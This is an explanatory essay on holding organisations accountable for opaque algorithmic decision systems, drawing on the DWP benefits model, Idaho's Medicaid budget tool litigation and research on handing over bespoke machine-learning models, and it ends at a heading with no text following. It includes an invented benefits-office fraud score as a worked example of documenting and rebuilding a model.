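# Accountability for black-box algorithmic systems: handover, documentation, logging and audit

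## What an opaque decision system is, and what it means to answer for one

An algorithmic decision system is software that scores or sorts cases so that an organisation can act on the result. Banks use such systems to set credit limits, employers to screen applicants, and public bodies to select benefit claims for fraud checks. Some trigger an action directly, such as a letter to a suspected fraudster. Most produce a number that staff read before deciding. A system is opaque, or a black box, when people can see its inputs and outputs but the process connecting them is secret, not understood, or both.

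Opacity makes mistakes harder to correct. According to *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), people cannot contest a decision that harms them if they cannot follow it, and staff who rely on the system cannot catch its errors.

### Where opacity comes from

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or a state may keep a system's workings secret. The person examining the system may lack the technical skill to understand it. Or the system may be so complex that even experts cannot understand it, which is common with machine learning, where software derives its rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The distinction matters because a remedy for one source can be useless against another.

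Disclosure deals with secrecy. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) mentions an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because an outside supplier's intellectual property covered it. The obstacle was legal, and a term in the supplier's contract could have removed it. In France, the family-benefits agency, Cnaf, has put on its website the source code of its current model for targeting checks. La Quadrature du Net, a campaign group challenging the algorithm in France's highest administrative court, says in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that the release came in January 2026 after earlier refusals. An organisation can also disclose material in confidence to a regulator or an auditor instead of publishing it.

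Publishing a system's code does little for people who cannot read it. Cobbe and colleagues object to the proposal to teach the public how models work, because people rarely have any choice about whether a system makes decisions about them, and they care more about its purpose and results than its mathematics. A competent body that asks questions on their behalf seems a more realistic remedy.

Publishing a system's details and teaching people about them help little when the system is too complex even for experts to understand. The remaining options are to test its behaviour from outside, record the human choices that surround it, build it so that people can examine it, or use something simpler.

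### The parts of accountability

All these remedies provide transparency by making information available, whereas accountability is a relation between people or organisations. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European government, gives the standard definition: an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a journalist or a boss.

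Scholars have disputed whether the last part belongs in the definition. Bovens keeps it, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, not its actual use, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still get wrongs put right. The consequences can also come from another body, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then pressures the minister.

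Answering for a system comes down, in practice, to five questions: who answers (the actor), to whom (the forum), for what, by what standard, and with what consequence. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) includes these five in its list of seven features. The other two are the context and the process by which the forum calls the actor to account. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, treats accountability as present only when there is an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* is more lenient, and counts an arrangement that lacks, say, enforcement as a surrogate for full accountability. The stricter reading is probably better for checking a real system, because it prompts the checker to look for missing parts.

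Deciding who should answer for a system is harder than it looks. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) treats the AI itself as the actor that must answer, and finds that too often nobody can question it, discuss its conduct with it or sanction it. For a scoring model, it makes more sense to treat the organisation that runs it as the actor, because a fine or a court order can change what an organisation does. Even then, the actor can be hard to identify. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017) recounts four reasons the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave in the 1990s: many people build and run a computer system, everyone treats bugs as inevitable, people blame the machine, and developers refuse liability for their products.

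A British case shows that a government department can disclose a lot about a system without being accountable for it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to pick out risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. A public DWP record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states the model's purpose and which team owns it. In July 2025 the department also published a fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). The model referred non-UK nationals to staff more often than UK nationals, although staff then turned down the same share of both. It also referred more people from some age groups than from the comparison group, those aged 35 to 44, and was right about them less often. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could measure, because too few of the people the model referred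 had answered its equality questions. The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, kept the model running and said it would retrain it.

That is a fair amount of candour, but the department chose the standard, applied it, gave the verdict and decided what should follow. Outsiders could read the assessment, but it gave them no power to ask further questions or reject the answers. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the department also went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

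One outside body, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), did take the matter up with DWP. The IMA monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit. According to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it raised concerns about nationality with the department, visited it, discussed classified information, and was satisfied that "nationality, or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. It closed the case with no further action and could not publish the detail. This exchange held DWP to account more than the fairness assessment did, but it was much less transparent, and outsiders cannot judge how thorough it was. Leaving nationality out of a model does not by itself prevent unequal treatment, since other inputs can act as proxies for it, and the department's own figures show unequal referral.

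### Kroll's argument that inscrutability is a choice

*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that an operator cannot escape accountability by saying that nobody knows why the model does what it does. Kroll calls this defence a category error, because it treats a matter of human conduct as a property of a machine. His argument is roughly that whoever built or bought the system for a purpose judged it adequate for that purpose by putting it to use, and so had reasons, good or bad. Others can ask for those reasons and check them against results without knowing how the mechanism works. A controller who has no reasons to give has deployed inadequate technology, which Kroll calls malpractice.

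He describes two ways to understand a system without tracing each computation. Intensional understanding comes from knowing about its design: who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the system in use meets the requirements. Extensional understanding comes from measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes. His example is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions. Journalists at ProPublica compared scores with later arrests and found that the score wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The design explains this disparity. The makers required a given score to mean the same risk for everyone, and unequal error rates follow mathematically from that requirement when arrest rates differ between groups. The requirement was a choice, which someone can defend or change.

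Hauer, Krafft and Zweig (2023), in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability*, point out that a learned system has two bodies of code, one that carries out the training and one that runs the resulting statistical model. The model depends on the training procedure, its settings and the data together, and with some methods even the order of the data changes the result. A team can therefore record every choice it made and still have no record of the rule the model applies, because no one wrote that rule. Reading the source code will not reveal it either. Hauer and colleagues consider access to the code insufficient for understanding a system's behaviour and, in most cases, unnecessary, since a third party can feed the model artificial cases and observe its output.

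Kroll's argument includes machine learning, and he grants that learned models are hard to understand as mechanisms. But he overstates his case when he calls the barrier "illusory". He says that fidelity to a proper specification demonstrates fitness for purpose. The specification for a learned model usually covers the target and an acceptable error rate, but does not cover most of the particular cases the model will meet. Tests can only sample those cases. Kroll himself accepts that audits are never guaranteed to uncover a system's mechanism.

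An organisation is still responsible for an opaque system because people choose the training data, the target, the measure of success and the score at which a case gets flagged. They also decide to go live with a limited understanding of the model. All these choices can be written down and checked by an outsider. An organisation that says it could not have understood the model can then be asked why it used the model on people. The makers of a general-purpose model cannot list every use in advance, so more of the responsibility falls on whoever puts it to a particular use. Kroll admits that what would count as sufficiently responsible behaviour is "almost entirely unexplored".

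### Reviewability

Kroll also writes that information about design decisions is always available. Cobbe and colleagues are less confident, and describe an "unwitting opacity" in which the people responsible for a system never thought to record what a reviewer would later need. Their account seems closer to how small projects work, where a specification may exist only in someone's head.

They propose reviewability, which means that an organisation should keep technical and organisational records at every stage so that a reviewer can assess both the whole decision process and any single decision. They took the idea from English administrative law, under which judges review the decisions of public bodies. The judge asks whether the official weighed everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had the facts right, avoided even the appearance of bias, and did not leave the decision entirely to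 somebody else. The judge mostly does not ask whether the official reached the right answer, and officials have no general duty to give reasons. Courts have long reviewed human decisions this way without direct access to the official's thinking.

Much of this also applies to a model. A reviewer can check the rule about relevance without understanding the model's internals, by looking at the factors the designer selected, the training data, the data staff entered for this applicant, and the output staff relied on.

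Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. Commissioning covers defining the problem, assessing the impact and making any purchase. Model building runs from collecting data to testing. Decision-making includes deployment, daily use and the consequences for people, and investigation includes audit and disclosure. Human steps occur throughout, and a system falls within the scheme even if a person takes the final decision. At DWP, for example, staff decide every case that the model refers. DWP says that it does not tell them that the referral came from the model, and that it mixes in control cases that the model did not rate as high-risk. A review of the model alone would miss this safeguard, and would also miss its failure if staff had learned to guess which cases the model had referred.

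For a system to be reviewable, Cobbe and colleagues want its records to be accurate, proportionate, relevant to the particular forum and comprehensible to the people who will read them. Recording everything threatens privacy and can hide a problem as effectively as secrecy can. Cobbe and colleagues do not prescribe how to build such a system, so an organisation still has to decide what to record. A reviewer has to look at outcomes as well as procedure, because a proper process can produce bad results.

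### An invented example: the benefits office

In an invented example, a single analyst at a benefits office built a model that gives each application a fraud score. The office handles 20,000 applications a year, half from group A and half from group B. The score flags 12% of group A's applications (1,200) and 9% of group B's (900), a total of 2,100 a year. The analyst is leaving, and an applicant whom the office refused has complained.

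Someone at the office may now propose an evaluation, an explanation, an impact assessment or an audit, perhaps without a clear idea of how they differ. An evaluation measures how the score performs. The two flag rates are a start, and it would help to add the share of flags in each group that turn out to be right. The analyst could do this alone, since it requires measuring the score but not judging the office.

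An explanation would show the applicant why this application got this score. That may be useful, though Kroll warns that wrong outputs come with explanations too, and that people tend to believe an answer because a machine gave it. But an explanation of one case cannot show the gap between 12% and 9%, which appears only across thousands of cases.

An impact assessment is a study of whom a system might harm and how to limit that harm. Ideally the office would have done one before it adopted the score. European data protection law requires one for some systems. The assessment's findings might show that the office foresaw the applicant's problem, but they cannot establish what happened to this application.

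An audit checks the system or its operator against a stated standard and ends in a reported judgement. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) also requires the check to be systematic, independent and evidence-based. It defines "auditability" as the features of a system and its surrounding processes that make such a check possible. The judgement depends heavily on the standard. People in group A are 1.33 times as likely as people in group B to get a flag. DWP treats any ratio outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 as notable, so by that standard the office has a disparity to look into. A different standard might require only that the flags be equally accurate in both groups, which cannot be determined from the flag rates.

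Whichever of these the office chooses, the office, not the analyst, answers for the score. To do so, it needs someone, for now the analyst, who can explain why the score uses the factors it does, what the analyst tried and dropped, and what staff should do when they see a flag.

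## Why one-off models are hard to hand to another engineer

A one-off, or bespoke, model serves one organisation and one purpose. Usually a few people build it without following a standard design that an outsider would recognise. The fraud score at the invented benefits office is such a model, and the analyst who built it alone is about to leave. The office needs a handover, in which another engineer takes over responsibility for running, changing and defending the model. That engineer will get the code, the data and perhaps some notes, but not the analyst's tacit knowledge, which is what the analyst knows about the model but never wrote down.

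Some of that knowledge stays unwritten because people are busy, and some because it is hard to write down, a difficulty programmers knew about long before machine learning was common.

### Naur's theory of a program

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that programmers chiefly produce an understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world, and that code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory in this sense can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, knows the laws and also recognises that they apply to both pendulums and planets.

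His main evidence is the history of a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. One team had written a good compiler, and a second team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second team had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and the first team's personal advice. Even so, several of its major proposals for adding the new features did not use facilities the compiler already had, and relied instead on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The first team saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

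The documentation had discussed the overlooked facilities at length. More documentation might not have helped, because the second team could not see that a particular passage answered the problem in front of it.

Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the supplier, yet they regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

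Naur concludes that a program's builder can do three things that documents cannot. First, the builder can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, and which parts of the world the program leaves out. Second, the builder can justify why each part is as it is. Third, the builder can see which existing feature a requested change resembles. Naur thinks this last ability cannot be reduced to rules, because people cannot state the criteria by which they recognize such similarities, just as they cannot for faces or tunes.

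Naur knew his two cases from his own work or heard about them from those involved, and they are weak evidence for a claim about what text can never do. The second team also got the compiler it wanted. The cases better support the narrower claim that documents work much better when readers can still question the people who wrote them. A fraud score is far smaller than an industrial monitoring system, and a competent engineer can probably read all of its code. But even a small model needs someone who can explain what a column of data represents in applicants' lives and why the analyst left another out.

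### What learning from data adds

A learned model gets its rules from data, so the next engineer has to understand the code and also the data, including how people collected and cleaned it.

Technical debt is Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the problems that shipping hasty work causes later. In 2015 Sculley and colleagues, drawing on experience at Google, argued that machine learning creates this debt in its own ways. Their best-known principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* with an engineer who changes the default value of one input from 0 to −1. This seemingly harmless edit can drastically change how the whole system behaves.

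The invented benefits office could easily run into this problem. Suppose that applicants may leave "months at current address" blank, that the analyst's code turns each blank into 0, and that the score falls by 2 points for every month at an address. A successor decides that 0 is misleading and fills the blanks with the average, 30 months. Applicants who left the box empty now score 60 points lower, and some drop below the level that triggers a check. The program runs without an error. Retraining the model does not restore the old behaviour, because training sets all the inputs' weights together, and changing one input can change the weights of the others. The cut-off that used to flag 2,100 people a year may then flag many more or many fewer.

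A successor can reasonably leave the model unchanged, but only for a while, because the world that supplies its data changes. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues about an input that sorted a number into bands with fixed boundaries. As the data shifted, the boundaries stopped making sense and the predictions went wrong. Systems that call on an outside company's AI model can also behave differently when the supplier updates that model, even though their owners have altered none of their own code. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) call this "change nothing, change everything" in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*

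Rebuilding a model from scratch would be a good test of whether a successor understands it, but many teams could not do it. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 50 interview and survey studies covering more than 4,758 practitioners, some of whom may have taken part in more than one study. Practitioners said that tracking data versions and origins was hard to achieve and that their tools gave too little support. They also found models hard to test because there was no specification to test against. Without a specification, a successor cannot tell whether a strange score is a fault or something the builder intended.

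### What practitioners say about handing over

*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) draws on interviews with 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, most of them outside the biggest technology companies. Data scientists and software engineers clashed mainly over requirements, training data, and fitting the model into the rest of the product. The organisations divided the work very differently. One had a single data scientist on a team of eight, who felt somewhat isolated. Another used a model that an outside company built and supplied as a finished service, so the product team had not built the part that was hardest to explain. Smaller organisations and newcomers to machine learning struggled more, and they seem the most likely to depend on one-off models.

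*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of interviews with 18 engineers who ran models in live use, covers undocumented knowledge most directly. Seven of the engineers raised it as a problem. One said nobody touched parts of a pipeline (the chain of programs that prepares data and runs a model) because they were already in production and the developer who knew most about them had left. Another said that most of the models at work dated from before their time. A third said of old, poorly documented models, "I don't have great expectations for what they should be doing". An engineer at a cybersecurity firm described a "pipeline jungle" so entangled that making a single change meant keeping a great deal of context in mind.

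One of these engineers said that the team learned faster than it could document, and that what people did write tended to disappear. Machine learning makes this more likely because engineers try many versions and keep few. They learn something from each discarded version, such as which promising input turned out to be useless, but the final code doesn't record it.

The builder may not know the reasons either. Four of the 18 talked about getting a good result first and working out why afterwards. One said that people "just try everything and then backfit some nice-sounding explanation". Naur assumed that a program's author could justify its parts. If the benefits office asks its analyst why the score uses a certain input, the true reason may be that adding it improved accuracy. A successor would learn more from the test results than from an explanation the analyst made up later.

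Handover can also go wrong before anyone has left the organisation. In *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2026, first published in 2023), Mailach and Siegmund analysed 73 recorded talks and discussions, totalling 66 hours, from an online community of people who put models into use. They identified 17 recurring failures, several of which concern a data scientist passing a model to the team that must run it. One speaker described "spending weeks and meetings and emails" helping a colleague get a model to load, then doing the same for the next version. In some cases the product team rewrote the entire model, often because the two groups used different languages and tools. Someone then had to check that the rewritten model still had the properties of the original.

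Speakers blamed differences in training and habits. Data scientists often did not test their code or follow coding conventions. Software engineers lacked the statistics to follow the model, so they treated it as a black box and kept returning with questions. A model can be opaque to the engineers who run it even when the data scientist who built it works nearby and is willing to explain it.

Another cause is the teams that supply the data. Mailach and Siegmund report that these teams sometimes change how they define or calculate a figure without telling anyone, and may not know that a model depends on it. One developer found out by chance that his training data was only one of several streams, which explained why the model performed badly once it went live. An engineer who takes over a model also depends on these teams, and may not know they exist.

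All three studies collected what people remembered and chose to tell. None followed a set of models through a change of staff and counted the failures. Mailach and Siegmund, who selected talks that dealt with such problems, decline to say how common each failure is. People recruited in different ways made similar complaints, which makes the causes believable, but how often handovers fail, and with what consequences, remains unknown.

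### Code that its author did not write

Naur could assume that whoever wrote a program had a theory of it, but developers who accept code from an AI tool may put their names to work they have never understood. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between how well a person or team understands software and how well they need to understand it for their present or future work. Its 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, contain repeated warnings that this debt builds up unseen while the code works and passes its tests, and appears only when somebody has to change the code or deal with a failure. The warnings are opinions and personal accounts, and many respond to the same blog post.

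*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that stalled in the eighth week of a course because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. She distinguishes this loss of understanding, or "cognitive debt", from "intent debt", the lack of any written record of goals and reasons. A team with both debts can hand over only the code, because its members cannot explain the system and have no record of the reasons behind it.

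Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured this loss of comprehension in an experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers. The experiment used three small Java programming tasks, which were to remove a line break from a piece of text, calculate grades, and calculate invoices. Each participant solved one task unaided, solved another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third, with the tasks assigned at random. The experimenters then planted errors, such as a number off by one or a reversed condition, in both of the participant's solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants then had to find the errors, a test they had not known was coming.

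| | Own code | Code generated with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time on the test | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked errors that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants worked about 20% faster on their own code than on code they had generated, and found 11% more errors (a difference of 8.5 percentage points). After adjusting for the task, its order and the participant's experience, Oertel and colleagues estimate that participants took 32.5 seconds per error on their own code and 41.6 on generated code. This difference in time is only just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.043).

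The comparison with unseen code is more relevant to a handover, because it puts the participant in roughly the position of a successor. People who had generated their code with AI did much better than people who had never seen the code before. Someone who has prompted, checked and assembled a program does know things about it, and is still worth questioning before they leave. How much they know probably depends on how they worked. Participants who copied more of the chatbot's code, and pasted more of the task description into their prompts, later took longer to find each error.

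The debt in this experiment also added little time. Using the chatbot cut average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to about 14 and a half, while the later test took only half a minute longer. But each task required a single short method, and the test came in the same session, when people could still remember their code. Participants attributed 59% of the errors they found in their own code to memory, against 34% in generated code. A successor usually has questions months later, when the author's memory has faded too, and the experiment did not measure how fast that happens.

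Participants used a modest AI, a compressed version of the open model Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off, and only through a chat window. It is hard to say which way a stronger tool would move the result. Oertel and colleagues point out that developers would have less to correct and so might learn less, but better code might also match their expectations and be easier to follow.

Other experiments they summarise are small and do not all agree. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, and those with AI help scored lower on a later quiz. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension among 21 people, although those who let the AI direct their work struggled once they had to work without it. Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website. Some used a coding agent, which carries out whole tasks by itself, and they could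 answer far fewer questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. This last result is probably the best guide to current practice. One developer told Lyu and colleagues that they had not personally written a single line of code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000.

### Whether AI can supply the missing understanding

If AI can write the code, a successor can presumably ask AI to explain and maintain it. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed another 80. One interviewee compared today's distrust of AI code to the early distrust of compilers, when programmers insisted on checking the machine code. Most of them eventually stopped writing machine code. Sixteen of the 20 said that agents had made their work faster, and none said that agents had made it slower. Some teams have begun to ask whether they need to understand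 the code. They propose to keep the specifications and tests and regenerate the program whenever they need it.

This is a strong reply as far as the code goes. An agent can trace a column of data through a tangled pipeline, write missing tests, or translate a data scientist's script into the product team's language. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt in this way, and suggests that a team could have an agent rebuild a feature just to learn how it works. Naur's argument does not rule out an AI that understands a program, either. He held that nobody can put the relevant likenesses into rules, but a model that learns from examples does not need stated rules. Software can now recognise faces, which was one of the examples Naur gave.

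Some of what a successor needs was never in the files. An interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that some knowledge passes by word of mouth. A developer can ask a colleague why the code looks as it does, "but the model has no way to ask". If the analyst at the hypothetical benefits office dropped an input because a lawyer objected to it over the phone, no agent can work that out from the code. The agent may instead give a plausible but invented reason, which one practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues considers worse than admitting ignorance. That seems right for an office that must justify its score to an applicant or a court.

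The comparison with compilers fails at the same point. A compiler starts from source code that fully determines what the program should do, but a request to an agent is usually vaguer. The agent fills the gaps with assumptions that perhaps nobody noticed or approved.

Teams can give agents some of the missing context by writing recurring pitfalls and historical constraints into files for them to read. Lyu and colleagues studied teams that do this, and 83.8% of survey respondents rated it effective. One interviewee's team also reconstructed project knowledge from old records. Both methods depend on someone having written the reasons down, so AI helps more with taking over a badly written model than with taking over one whose reasons were never recorded.

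### Idaho's Medicaid budget tool

A public body that cannot or will not explain a one-off calculation may have to do so in court. Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare sets a yearly spending limit for each participant in a Medicaid programme that pays for services to help adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. Medicaid is the American public health insurance scheme for people with low incomes or disabilities. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2012), the department's "budget tool" software calculated the limit from information that assessors supplied. A contractor hired the assessors, so the knowledge behind each figure was spread over at least two organisations.

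In July 2011 the department changed the tool's weights, variables and constant, and many budgets fell. Its notices gave the new amount but no reason for the decrease, according to a summary of the case by the legal database Midpage. Courthouse News Service mentions a benchmark budget that dropped from $54,965 to $24,476, a cut of about 55%. Participants sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, complaining, among other things, that the department refused to disclose a "secret" algorithm.

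The court ordered the department to restore the earlier level of services temporarily. It then refused to approve the department's proposed form of notice because the notice did not explain the reductions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho later recalled that this notice had made it very difficult for participants to find out why their budgets had fallen, and had left them unable to challenge the cuts effectively. That violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. In a 2014 ruling quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014), Judge Lynn Winmill objected that participants were told only in general terms that several factors might have affected their budgets, when they needed to know which ones had. A federal appeals court upheld the decision on the notice in 2015.

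Weights, variables and a constant are the parts of a weighted sum. If the tool worked that way, each budget was

B = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where c is the constant, each x is a fact about the participant, and each w is the weight that the tool gives to that fact. The department could then have explained any cut by setting the old sum beside the new one and subtracting term by term. A participant would have learned, for example, that $3,000 of the loss came from the constant and $9,000 from a lower weight on one kind of need (the amounts are invented). An expert can follow such a formula easily, so its complexity was no reason to leave the explanation out.

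The participant would next have asked why the department lowered that weight, which subtraction cannot show. Only the people who revised the tool in 2011 knew, unless they had recorded their reasons, and the department was still defending the tool years later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's decision in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, signed in March 2016, went beyond the wording of the notices. The court held that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and ordered substantial new safeguards, according to *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the participants.

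The court later approved a settlement that required the department to develop a new system with input from participants and their families. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has yet to introduce a fair one. In 2024, thirteen years after the department changed the weights, the court appointed a special master (an outside official who assists the judge) to speed up the work.

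## Handing a model over and testing that the handover worked

A handover has worked if the new engineer can run, change and defend the model without asking the person who built it. The organisation should test this before the builder leaves, while the builder can still fill any gaps. A careful organisation would take seven steps: name an owner, enter the model in an inventory, freeze everything used to produce it, list what the files leave out, have the new engineer rebuild the model alone, have the new engineer make and defend one change, and only then release the builder.

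Most of these steps have precedents in American bank supervision, where regulators have probably tested such rules for longer than in any other field. Banks use models to grant loans, value investments and decide how much capital to hold. One of their regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997. The fullest guidance is the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). It does not require rebuilding the model, which would be a stricter test than any the regulators proposed.

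### Preparing the handover

The owner is the person inside the organisation who is responsible for the model's use and performance. At the invented benefits office this would be the head of fraud checks. The incoming engineer can maintain the score but cannot decide whether the office should keep using it. Naming an owner takes one meeting, which also shows whether any manager will take responsibility for the model. If none will, the office has a good reason to switch it off.

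An inventory lists every model that an organisation is using, is developing or has recently retired. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to record each model's purpose, its actual use and any restrictions, where its inputs come from, who built and checked it, when the next check is due, and how long the model should remain valid. Entering one model takes an hour or two, although somebody then has to keep the list up to date. The entry may show that the model takes data from another model, or that a team its builder has never met relies on it. If the office's debt collectors have started using the fraud score to decide whom to chase first, the successor needs to know before changing anything.

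The builder then makes a fixed copy of the data, the code, the trained model and the software environment, meaning the exact versions of the programming language and every library the code uses. The copy must include the random seed. Training often uses random numbers, for instance to choose which past cases to hold back for testing, and starting from the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers. The builder should also save the model's scores for a fixed set of applications, so that the successor can compare new scores with them.

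Freezing takes a day or two and shows what is missing, such as a data file that was overwritten by the next month's. For a benefits office, the larger burden is legal, because the copy holds personal details of thousands of applicants, and the office must justify keeping them and restrict who can open them. Once the copy is made, only approved people should be able to alter the code, and the system should log every change, as the regulators required of banks.

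Next, the builder lists the model's assumptions, manual steps and known failures. The assumptions need particular care. Lewis and colleagues traced most mismatches between data scientists, software engineers and operations staff to wrong assumptions about the model, according to *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (Busquim, Villamizar and colleagues, 2024).

Builders forget to mention things they do automatically, so the successor should sit beside the builder through one full cycle, from raw data to flagged cases, and write down every action that is not in the code. The list of failures can usefully start with cases in which staff overruled the score, since the Federal Reserve and OCC treated frequent overrides as a sign that a model needs revision. Both tasks together take perhaps a week of the builder's time, and the builder may have little interest in helping.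 The same regulators noted that people who know a model well may not see the value of documenting it, and told banks to provide incentives for doing so.

### The rebuild

The successor now tries to reproduce the model and its flags from the raw data on a clean computer, using only the files and the notes. The builder stays on site but does not help. The successor writes down any questions, each of which marks a gap in the notes. This step probably takes the most engineering time, two or three weeks even for a small model.

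In the invented example, the successor rebuilds the fraud score and runs it on last year's 20,000 applications. The rebuilt model agrees with the original on 19,400 of them, or 97%. It also flags 2,100 people, as many as the original did, but they are not all the same people. An office that looked only at the agreement rate and the number of people flagged would probably accept the rebuild.

| | Rebuilt model flags | Rebuilt model does not flag | Total |
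|---|---|---|---|
| Original flags | 1,800 | 300 | 2,100 |
| Original does not flag | 300 | 17,600 | 17,900 |
| Total | 2,100 | 17,900 | 20,000 |

The rebuilt model flags only 1,800 of the 2,100 people the original flagged, or 86%. It does not flag the other 300 and flags 300 new people instead, so about one in seven of its flags is for a different person.

Overall agreement misleads here because flags are rare, and two models can easily agree about the many people whom neither would flag. A model that flagged nobody at all would agree with the original on 17,900 applications, or 89.5%. Suppose that both models flag the same share f of all cases, and that the rebuild reproduces a share r of the original flags. Then

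agreement = 1 − 2f(1 − r)

The formula includes a 2 because each misplaced flag causes two disagreements, one about the person who lost it and one about the person who got it instead. With f = 0.105 and r = 0.857, agreement is 0.97. The rarer the flags, the less r affects agreement. If the office flagged only 1% of applications, a rebuild that reproduced none of the original flags would still agree with the original on 98% of applications.

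The office should therefore base its pass mark on the flags and set it before the rebuild, when nobody has a result to defend. The successor should also count the lost and new flags in each group. If 200 of the 300 lost flags belonged to group B and 200 of the 300 new ones to group A, group A's flag rate would rise from 12% to 13% and group B's would fall from 9% to 8%, even though overall agreement would still be 97%.

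To find the cause, the successor loads the analyst's saved model and scores the same applications with it. The flags match exactly, so the difference must come from training. The successor then notices that the raw file contains more past cases than the saved model's training summary shows. The analyst, now allowed to speak, remembers using a spreadsheet to delete every application that someone had withdrawn before staff checked it. The office's case system marks those applications "no fraud found", although nobody checked them. The deletion was in neither the code nor the notes. This illustrates the risk of spreadsheets, which the Federal Reserve and OCC singled out as "particularly prone to model risk".

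The analyst had a sensible reason for the filter, but nobody else knew it. If the analyst had already left, a successor might have found the missing cases but would have had to guess why they were missing. Now the successor can add the filter to the code, record the reason and run the rebuild again. Any remaining difference would point to another unrecorded step.

Even a perfect match would show only that the successor can reproduce the score, including any flaws in it. The regulators similarly warned that a good match between two models can give a bank "a false degree of comfort". The office also needs the results of the checks, not just the comparison, to know which 300 people it was right to flag.

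### When exact reproduction is impossible

Sometimes no successor can reproduce the original model exactly. The builder may not have kept the random seed. Computers that divide a calculation among many processors may add the numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and training can magnify these tiny differences. Privacy rules may have forced the office to delete old records. If the system relies on another company's AI model, that company may have withdrawn the version the builder used.

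If randomness prevents an exact rebuild, the successor needs to know how much chance alone changes the results. The builder can measure this by training the model several times with different seeds and counting how many flags change between runs. If the runs typically reproduce 98% of each other's flags, a rebuild that reproduces only 86% has some other problem. If the runs also reproduce only 86%, the rebuild may be fine, but about one flag in seven depends on chance in training, which the office would have trouble justifying to the people it investigates.

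If the old data no longer exists, the successor cannot test the handover by retraining the model. They can still check that the saved model gives the expected scores for a set of made-up applications, and then train a replacement on newer data. The office should treat this replacement as a new model, with its own checks.

### A change that the successor has to defend

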